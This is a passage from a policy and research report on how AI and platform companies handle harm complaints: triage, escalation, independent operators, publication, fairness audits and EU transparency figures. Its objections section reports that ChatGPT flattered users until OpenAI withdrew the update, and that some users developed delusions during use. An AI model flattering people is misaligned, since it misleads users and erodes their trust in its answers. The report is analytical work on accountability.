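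A bank or a maker of hiring software could copy this, but the largest platforms get too many complaints to do so. In the EU, platforms receive internal complaints at more than 800 times the aviation system's rate. Software will have to do the first review of most of them, and companies can reserve human reviewers for the cases where a mistake would do the most harm.

A deadline is useful only if the company has the staff to meet it. If the company in the example had to decide every case within 15 days, it could comply only by sending about 800 people a week an answer that nobody had thought about. Separate deadlines for each stage are more realistic, with an automatic receipt at once, a first look within days, and a decision by a date that depends on how serious the harm is. Wei and Heim similarly suggest that companies reporting severe incidents to a government send a short notice soon after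 discovery and the details later.

Reporters also need time to reply. If the platform asks Ioana a question and closes her case when she has not replied after two days, the follow-up questions will mostly help people who check their email often.

### An escalation step open to all

The last rule in the table sets aside 40 of the 200 places for reports that the score did not flag but that a journalist or politician has raised. At the usual rate of 30%, the other 160 places include 48 severe cases. If four of the 40 escalated cases are severe, the total is 52, eight fewer than with the score alone. Matching the score alone would require 12 of the 40 to be severe, or somewhat fewer if staff gave up the 40 flagged reports with the lowest scores.

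The company could offer a similar step to everyone by letting anyone whose report has not been reviewed ask for a second look, if they add a new fact or describe a consequence that the form did not capture. The score misses 40 severe cases among the 800 reports it does not flag. Suppose 30 of those 40 people ask for a second look, and so do 70 of the other 760. If the company draws 40 of these 100 requests by lot, it will reach 12 severe cases on average and do as well as with the score alone. If fewer people with minor problems ask, it will do better.

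The step for requesting a second look would need to ask for facts that staff can check, because otherwise everyone has a reason to call their case urgent. The step also favours confident people, so the company should mention it in every reply and offer help with using it. Enquiries from journalists, politicians and the company's own staff could go through the same step. This would also protect staff, because they could tell a senator's office that the case will get a second look on the same terms as anyone else's.

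### Who runs the channel

Dai and colleagues distinguish three kinds of operator. The company that makes the AI system has the most information and can fix the fault itself, but it may define the problem narrowly or ignore what it finds. An organisation that uses the system, such as a hospital, can change how its staff use it and press the maker for corrections. An outside body, such as a government agency or a charity, can apply legal or public pressure, but it usually sees only the reports.

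An independent channel can receive reports that would otherwise never be made. In October 1974 a United Airlines crew had an incident that foreshadowed the crash of TWA Flight 514 that December, but United told only its own pilots. The FAA then asked NASA to run a reporting system for the whole industry. According to NASA's *CALLBACK* newsletter, the FAA chose NASA because it was separate from the bodies that enforce rules and investigate accidents. The FAA still helps fund the system. Wei and Heim add that regulators may avoid asking for reports that could make them look bad.

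The model does not work everywhere. NASA also runs a version for US railways, but only 23 of about 800 companies joined, and some left because they thought it ineffective. Wei and Heim doubt that AI developers would be keener, since they compete fiercely and share little about their models. Low participation would be a serious problem for a system that relies on reports from companies and their staff, but less so for one that takes reports from the public, who do not need the industry's permission. The operator of a public system would still need the power to make companies respond.

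Companies have tried paying outsiders to find faults. A bias bounty rewards people who show that an AI system treats some group unfairly. *Bound by the Bounty*, a 2023 paper on a workshop with queer participants, argues that such schemes can let a company look responsible without giving up control, which it calls "ethics-washing". According to the Montreal AI Ethics Institute's summary, participants worried that a platform's ban on sexual content could stop queer people from describing the bias they wanted to report. The Algorithmic Justice League found that the firms that run bounties for security flaws tend to favour the companies that pay them, for example when deciding whether a report can become public.

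Charities, by contrast, are short of money. Dai and colleagues mention UberCheats, a now-defunct browser extension for checking drivers' pay. CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, proposes a public system that combines compulsory reports from companies, voluntary reports from professionals and reports from citizens. All reports would go to an independent body, and a separate agency would investigate the most serious incidents.

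For someone like Ioana, speed and independence both matter. Her report could go first to the company, which can reopen her account the same day, with a copy sent automatically to an outside body. That body would decide the cases the two sides cannot settle and look for patterns across companies. The CFPB already does part of this for bank complaints, though it does not decide who is right.

### Replies and publication

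A useful reply states the decision, the reason and the next step, and the reporter can show it to the dispute body or a court. Dai and colleagues suggest contacting reporters again if their reports helped reveal a wider problem. If the platform rejects Ioana's appeal in March and learns in June that its software misjudges beach photographs, it should reopen her case without waiting for her to ask.

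Aggregated individual reporting, as Dai and colleagues call it, is meant to find that kind of pattern. People affected by a particular AI system report their experiences, the operator combines the reports over time, and certain results lead to action, such as withdrawing an update or opening an investigation. The US system for reporting vaccine side effects works this way and is used to find reactions that appear more often than expected. Doctors first noticed that heart inflammation seemed common after COVID-19 vaccination, and later analysis of the reports showed that the risk was concentrated in younger men. Dai and colleagues think that breaking the reports down by age and sex from the start would have revealed this sooner.

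They contrast this with the CFPB, which gets people individual answers but, as far as they knew, had not used its complaints as a whole to bring about enforcement or new laws. A channel for AI harms could do both with one form. The conflict between learning and accountability need not prevent this, because people who have been harmed don't have to fear a fine.

Unequal reporting can still hide a pattern. Suppose a group makes up 20% of a lender's applicants, and software wrongly refuses its members twice as often as it does other applicants. If the group reports harms at 39% of the usual rate, as Raval's figures imply for entirely Black areas in US fraud cases, it will send about 16% of the reports. An operator checking for groups that send more than their share of reports would miss the problem. One statistical test that Dai helped develop therefore includes an assumption about how much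 reporting rates may differ.

Publication lets outsiders check what the operator has missed. The aviation system puts anonymised reports in a public database and sends warnings to people who can fix the problem. By the end of 2023 it had received about 2.07 million reports and sent 7,436 warnings, or about one for every 280 reports. NASA cannot order anyone to act, but its warnings do lead to changes. After one, Los Angeles airport agreed to enlarge and move a painted marking that was hard to see in bad weather. Published statistics can also help people to organise. Dai and colleagues describe Fairfare, a tool for collecting data on ride-hailing drivers' pay, whose figures have influenced legislation.

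Published reports can identify victims, and details of a security weakness can help attackers. Wei and Heim point out that companies may keep fewer records if they expect to see them in court. An operator can avoid most of these problems by publishing the number of reports, waiting times and outcomes for each type of harm, together with narratives it has edited to protect the people in them.

### Objections

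A case that a journalist or a senator takes up is probably more likely to be serious. In the triage example, 5% of the unflagged reports are severe, against 10% of those that the press or politicians raise. But 30% of the flagged reports are severe, so staff who review an escalated case instead of a flagged one are less likely to find a severe harm.

The harms that escalation reveals also depend on which reports spread. Examples of ChatGPT's flattery spread on Twitter, and OpenAI withdrew the update behind it. Around the same time, people on Reddit were describing relatives who had developed "spiritual delusions" while using ChatGPT. By June 2025, national publications had covered these cases, but OpenAI had not posted about them. Dai and colleagues acknowledge that delusions are harder to fix than a bad update. They also suspect that Twitter's likes and reposts showed how widespread the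 flattery was, while Reddit threads and magazine features presented the delusions as individual stories.

A company can use this information without moving the famous case ahead of others. If a journalist's enquiry reveals a fault, staff can search the waiting reports for similar cases and review them all together, so that the enquiry also helps people the journalist has never heard of.

Another objection is that making reports easier to write will bring in many false or machine-written ones. This happened to curl, a widely used free program for transferring data. Its developers paid rewards for reports of security flaws, and people began using AI to write plausible reports of flaws that did not exist. ITPro's *A torrent of AI slop submissions* reports seven submissions in 16 hours.

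LWN, a news site about free software, describes what the lead developer, Daniel Stenberg, tried. He asked reporters to declare whether they had used AI, which worked for three or four reports before people stopped admitting it. He banned offenders, but they could open new accounts the next day. Shaming them in public helped a little. In January 2026 he ended the rewards but still let people report flaws, according to TechRadar's *Curl will stop bug bounties program due to avalanche of AI slop*. Stenberg also knew of more than a hundred good reports written with AI's help, according to *curl Removes Bug Bounties*, so rejecting all AI-assisted reports would have lost those too.

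A complaint channel cannot fully copy Stenberg's solution, because the reward for a false complaint is often the remedy itself, such as a refund or the removal of a rival's post. False complaints could keep staff from reaching many severe cases. Suppose people send the company in the example enough fake reports that the score flags 300 of them along with the 200 genuine ones. If staff review 200 of those 500 at random, they will reach 24 severe cases on average instead of 60.

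Follow-up questions would also help, because someone with a real complaint can usually say when the bank took the money or which photograph the platform removed, while someone sending hundreds of invented complaints often cannot. If such questions removed nine in ten of the fakes, staff would reach about 52 severe cases, not counting the time the questions take. Some genuine reporters will be unable to answer, for instance because the platform has locked them out of their records, so staff should check complaints with missing answers instead of rejecting them automatically. Polished writing is a bad test of whether a complaint is genuine or fake, since the people who rely most on a language model may be those who find writing hardest.

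The last objection is that equality slows down urgent cases. Giving every report an equal chance of review would do so, since a lottery reaches 20 severe cases and the score reaches 60, but treating equal harms equally puts severe cases first. The help that goes with it can still cause delay, and a girl whose fake nude is spreading through her school cannot wait while the company asks questions. For harms like hers, the company can hide the picture first and ask questions afterwards. In the aviation system, analysts can likewise send a warning when they first screen a report, before anyone has analysed it in full.

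This treatment might go only to people who know how to sound urgent, so the form should ask everyone whether anyone is in danger and whether the harm is getting worse by the hour.

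## Testing whether a channel treats people equally

A company can ask everyone the right questions and still serve one group much worse than another. Its own files show only part of the difference because they leave out people who never reported anything.

Suppose an auditor compares how the channel that Declan and Ioana used treats people who write the main language fluently, like him, and people who do not, like her. The platform has wrongly closed the accounts of 1,000 people in each group.

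| Stage | Fluent writers | Other writers | Rate, fluent | Rate, others | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Harmed | 1,000 | 1,000 | | | |
| Filed a report | 300 | 120 | 30% | 12% | 2.5 |
| Got a decision | 240 | 96 | 80% | 80% | 1.0 |
| Got a remedy | 96 | 29 | 40% | 30% | 1.3 |
| Remedies per person harmed | | | 9.6% | 2.9% | 3.3 |

Multiplying the ratios for each stage gives the total (2.5 × 1.0 × 1.32 = 3.3). Most of the gap comes from filing, where the ratio is 2.5. That ratio is realistic, since Raval's US fraud data showed a difference of almost that size between entirely Black areas and areas with no Black residents.

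A company that checks only its own files will find that both groups get decisions equally often and that fluent writers win somewhat more of them. Closing that gap completely would raise the other group's remedies from 29 to 38, while fluent writers receive 96. Getting the other group to file as often as fluent writers would instead raise its remedies to about 72.

The company may not be sure that the gap it can see is real. With 240 decisions in one group and 96 in the other, chance alone would produce a gap this large about 9% of the time, above the usual 5% threshold. The difference in filing is far too large to be chance, but the company has no record of it.

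### Choosing the groups

The auditor should choose the groups before seeing any results. Someone who makes ten independent comparisons between equally treated groups, each with a 5% risk of a false alarm, has about a 40% chance of finding at least one false gap. Priest guarded against this by registering the main hypotheses in advance and testing them once, on complaints not used in the earlier analysis.

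Companies often do not know their users' race, income or first language. *What Must a Fairness Audit Report When Demographic Data Is Incomplete?* notes that this information may be missing more often for some groups than for others. The 2025 paper proposes nine items that an audit should disclose so that readers can tell real harm to a group from noise.

The timing of the question also matters. Suppose the company sends a survey after the decision, and half of the 67 less fluent writers it refused are too annoyed to answer. The group's success rate will then appear to be about 46%, higher than the fluent writers' 40%. The company should instead put an optional question on the form and hide the answers from the staff who decide.

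### Estimating how many people were harmed

When the harm is the company's own decision, the company already has a list of everyone who might have suffered it. Suppose a platform closed 20,000 accounts in one group. Independent reviewers check 400 of those closures, chosen at random whether or not anyone appealed, and find that 20 were wrong. The platform therefore wrongly closed an estimated 1,000 accounts in that group, with sampling error giving a range of roughly 600 to 1,400.

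Nobody has a complete list of the girls shown in fake nudes, so to estimate how many cases go unreported, an auditor needs surveys, lists of victims from court cases or, where several people see the same problem, duplicate reports. *Scaling the Queue* (2026), on New York's 311 service, uses duplicate reports to estimate how readily people in each area complain, and adjusts the number of complaints for this before comparing areas.

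Mengesha and colleagues rank the ways of making such an estimate. The best is to take the number from an authoritative source, the next best is to combine partial sources, and after that comes asking experts for a plausible range. If the top of that range is more than 100 times the bottom, or the experts cannot agree, they recommend giving no estimate. Public incident databases provide only a minimum.

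A rough estimate may still be good enough. If the true number of less fluent writers harmed were anywhere from 500 to 2,000, the gap per person harmed would be between 1.7-fold and 6.6-fold. It would disappear only if the number were about 300, less than a third of the estimate.

Without any estimate, the auditor can still check whether a group sends more than its share of reports. *From Individual Experience to Collective Evidence* (2025) describes a test in which the auditor first picks a factor, β, and then checks whether the group's share of reports exceeds β times its share of the population. Suppose a group makes up 20% of a lender's applicants and sends 30% of the complaints. If its members are at most 1.2 times as ready to complain as the average applicant, that readiness could raise their share of complaints to at most 24%. A share of 30% therefore suggests that the lender harms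 them at least 1.25 times as often as the average applicant. The test will still miss harm to a group that rarely complains.

### Sending matched reports

A matched audit tests the stages after a report is filed. The auditor has to keep the facts, evidence, form, category, length and timing the same and vary only a feature such as the name or the fluency of the writing. The accounts behind the reports have to match too. For their audit of X, Li and colleagues opened all ten posting accounts within three days, gave none of them a profile picture and had them follow similar numbers of accounts about neutral subjects such as cooking and pets.

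The number of reports needed in each group is:

n = (1.96 + 0.84)² × [p₁(1 − p₁) + p₂(1 − p₂)] ÷ (p₁ − p₂)²

Here p₁ and p₂ are the two success rates that the auditor wants to tell apart. The 1.96 limits the risk of a false alarm to 5%, and the 0.84 gives an 80% chance of detecting a real gap. For success rates of 40% and 30%:

n = 7.84 × (0.24 + 0.21) ÷ 0.01 = 353

An auditor needs about 350 reports per group, or 700 in all, to detect a ten-point difference. Telling 40% from 35% takes about 1,470 per group, because halving the gap roughly quadruples the number needed. Li's team expected a large difference between X's two forms, calculated that 34 posts would be enough and used 50. That sample was large enough to distinguish a removal rate of 100% from one of 0%, but would be far too small to detect a ten-point difference between victims of different races.

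The formula assumes the company decides each report separately. If staff handle five reports from the same person as one batch, as X seems to have done, the auditor needs 350 batches.

A test of software needs fewer complaints than a test of human reviewers, because software can judge the same complaint in many styles. A human reviewer would notice the repetition. Detecting a gap of half a percentage point in payment rates of about 8% would take some 48,000 separate complaints per group. Priest could measure gaps that small with 1,000 complaints because the software judged each one in all 36 styles, so each complaint served as its own comparison.

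An audit also needs to include some reports that ought to succeed. If a channel rejects even the clearest cases, equal results across groups don't show that it is fair. In 2024, for example, an audit that compared outcomes across victims' races for reports made through X's nudity form might have found no difference, because X removed nothing reported that way.

### What an audit costs other people

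Invented reports take attention away from real victims. Li's team chose X over Reddit partly because Reddit's volunteer moderators would have had to look at the images. The team calculated that its 25 copyright claims added about 0.017% to the number X receives in a year. The effect would be much larger at a smaller company. One that can review 200 reports a week would need three and a half weeks to review 700 extra reports.

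Ethics committees may not consider this burden. Li's university classed the study as "not regulated" because it technically involved no human subjects, and the researchers took this as evidence that these committees offer only limited guidance.

If the company cooperates, an auditor can test a copy of its software, so that test reports don't delay real complaints. The company could also experiment with real complaints by hiding names and profile pictures from reviewers in a random half of cases. If the gap between groups is smaller in that half, the reviewers were probably reacting to names and faces. An auditor should never accuse a real person in an invented report or send an invented report to an emergency channel.

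### Fair on average and still erratic

Suppose a platform decided every appeal by a random draw with a 40% chance of success. No group would have a better chance than another, so the platform would pass any test for differences between groups. But two identical appeals would get different answers 48% of the time (2 × 0.4 × 0.6). Software that refused every appeal written in Romanian would be grossly unfair, even though it would always give the same appeal the same answer.

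The auditor therefore needs to measure both the difference in success rates between groups and how often two versions of the same report get different decisions. In Priest's experiment, the gaps between groups were tiny, but for 14.6% of complaints, GPT-4o-mini awarded money when the complaint was written in some styles but not in others. For GPT-5-mini, the figure was 22.9%.

The two problems also need different solutions. Rewriting complaints in one standard style narrowed some gaps between groups but did not clearly make individual decisions more consistent. A company that publishes a single fairness score could therefore improve the score while leaving one of the problems untouched. Where people make the decisions, the company can give the same random sample of files to two reviewers who do not know about each other and count how often they disagree.

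### The escalation share

To compare the formal queue with escalated cases, the company has to record how each remedy came about. The escalation share is:

escalation share = remedies that came by a side route ÷ all remedies

A side route is any form of escalation. Staff should record who made contact, and when, before they act on the case. The reporting template in the European Commission's *Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2024/2835* (2024) offers a model. It requires platforms to give separate figures for trusted flaggers, including the number of notices, the median time to act and the number of actions. A company could add the same columns for the press, politicians and its own staff.

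Some requests for favours will go unrecorded, like the WhatsApp messages that Meta's partners sent to people they knew. An auditor can look for these favours by listing every account that staff restored by hand and checking whether each had a successful appeal. Any account without one was probably restored outside the normal appeals process.

The escalation share misleads when escalated cases are more serious. Suppose a company receives 10,000 reports and journalists or politicians raise 100 of them. Severe cases succeed 60% of the time and minor ones 5%, whether or not they are escalated.

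| Route | Severe reports | Minor reports | Remedies | Success rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Formal queue | 900 | 9,000 | 990 | 10% |
| Escalated | 80 | 20 | 49 | 49% |

Escalation made no difference to the outcome of cases. Escalated cases make up 1% of the reports but 4.7% of the remedies because journalists and politicians picked mostly severe cases, which are remedied more often. The auditor should compare cases of similar severity, and the people who grade severity should not know which cases a newspaper asked about, since they may otherwise call a case severe because it is famous.

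Cases are more revealing when the queue refused them and the company then granted them after an outside enquiry, with no new facts. Severity cannot explain the change, because the case is the same. A company with many such cases is wrongly refusing people and correcting its mistakes only for those who have outside help.

A low escalation share doesn't prove that the queue is good either, because it may mean that few people can reach a journalist, or that the company grants so many trivial requests in the queue that escalated remedies look rare.

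### What published figures allow

The largest platforms in the EU must publish reports every six months in a standard format, and the first in that format appeared in February 2026. These reports, the dispute bodies' reports and the CFPB's data contain enough information for some of these measures but not others.

| Measure | EU platform reports | Dispute bodies | CFPB data |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reports per person harmed | No | No | Only with a separate list of victims |
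| Successes per decision | Yes, but not by group | Rulings, but not always remedies | Yes, by area, as the companies report it |
| Time taken | Median | Yes | Only whether the company met the deadline |
| Steadiness of decisions | No | No | No |
| Escalation share | Only for trusted flaggers | No | No |

Appeal success rates vary widely between platforms. In the second half of 2025, according to Maynard, YouTube reversed 9.6% of the decisions that users appealed, TikTok 46.2% and the shopping site SHEIN 93.5%. Google Search listed 17.8 million complaints but no outcomes. A high rate could mean generous reviewers or careless first decisions, and a low rate could mean accurate first decisions or appeals that nobody reads. A platform that wrongly removed 1,000 listings and restored 935 would have a higher reversal rate than one that wrongly removed ten and restored five.

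The closest thing to a comparison between groups is a requirement to report the accuracy of moderation software in each official EU language. Trujillo and colleagues found that Facebook and Instagram reported figures for all 24 languages, LinkedIn for 22 and X for seven. Snapchat, TikTok and YouTube reported by country instead, and Pinterest gave no breakdown. Even complete figures would cover only the software, not appeals.

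Complaints per user are also unreliable. YouTube reported 47 million monthly users in the Netherlands, which has about 18 million people. The European Commission says it held a workshop with platforms and national regulators on 2 December 2026 to discuss the quality of the data, including inconsistencies between the reports and the Commission's database.

The law gives priority to notices from trusted flaggers. This is not a form of escalation, but it is the closest thing to a side route that outsiders can measure. The available figures conflict, however. Trusted flaggers' share of the actions that followed notices is more than four times as high in the platforms' own reports as in the EU database.

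Decisions by out-of-court dispute bodies show how often an outsider disagrees with the platforms. Appeals Centre Europe, one such body in Dublin, received more than 24,000 disputes from April 2025 to March 2026 and disagreed with the platform in 59% of the cases where it could see the content. Its next report, covering October 2025 to September 2026, gives 43,000 disputes and a disagreement rate of about three quarters. The rate may have risen because the platforms' decisions got worse or because people with stronger cases found the Centre. In its *Transparency Report* (2026), the Centre says it is still pressing platforms to tell it consistently whether they have carried out its decisions. Without that information, nobody can calculate how many people got a remedy.

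These rules are only beginning to apply to AI companies. The Commission designated ChatGPT a very large search engine in August 2026, as the law professor Steve Peers notes, so OpenAI must publish its first report within six months. The template mainly covers illegal content and moderation decisions, so it may have no column for a complaint that ChatGPT told someone to stop taking their medication. A firm that sells hiring software does not have to publish such a report.

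Researchers vetted by a national regulator can ask the largest platforms for internal data, according to the European Commission's *How the Digital Services Act enhances transparency online*. They could fill in most of this section's first table for Declan's platform by asking for appeals by language and area, and for a sample of closures that nobody appealed.

### How companies can improve the figures without helping anyone

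A company with a target for response times can meet it by refusing cases quickly. TikTok reported that it reviewed 88.7% of the content users flagged within 24 hours, and took a median of 3.05 hours to act on reports of illegal hate speech, according to Social Media Today. These figures don't measure whether the decisions were right. An outsider can estimate the share of wrong decisions to within about five percentage points by re-reading 400 randomly chosen closed cases.

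Leaving difficult cases open can also make a company's response times look faster. If a company closes 45 of 100 appeals within an hour and never answers the other 55, the median time for closed cases is an hour or less. The company should instead report how many of the people who filed in a given month had an answer after a week, a month and three months.

How a company classifies appeals can also change the success rate. Automattic, which owns the blogging site Tumblr, received 153 appeals from people whose reports it had supposedly turned down. It approved one, rejected eight and classified 144 as invalid, meaning that they did not challenge an earlier decision. The success rate is 11% without the invalid appeals and 0.7% with them. Automattic may have classified them all correctly, but another company could use the same label to hide refusals.

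A company can also reduce the number of complaints by suspending people who complain. Platforms reported 1,654,304 suspensions for "manifestly unfounded complaints" in the second half of 2025, and YouTube made 1,516,915 of them. Many of the complaints may have been spam, but a person suspended for appealing disappears from later statistics. The auditor should re-read a sample of the complaints that led to suspensions.

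Tiresome forms make people give up on complaints. On 30 November 2026 the Commission made binding a promise by Meta to put its tool for reporting illegal content within two clicks, instead of 11 to 20, according to The Brussels Times. If 5% of people gave up at each click, two clicks would lose about 10% of them, 11 would lose 43% and 20 would lose 64%. Meta has four months to make the change, and auditors can then compare notices from before and after it. If notices in some languages or from some countries rise much more than others, the old form was probably discouraging those people from reporting.

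### Publishing the results

Companies should publish the number of people in each group at each stage, as well as percentages, so that readers can recalculate the rates. The figures should include every report received, the cases still open, the people whose group is unknown and the uncertainty range for any estimate of how many people were harmed. If a group is so small that readers could recognise someone in it, the company can combine it with another.

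The European Commission's *Procedures to ensure consistent complaints-handling* (2025) requires firms that deal in crypto-assets to continuously analyse how many complaints they receive and how long each step takes. To test for equal treatment, a regulator could extend that duty to AI companies and also require them to record each complainant's group and how the case reached the person who decided it.
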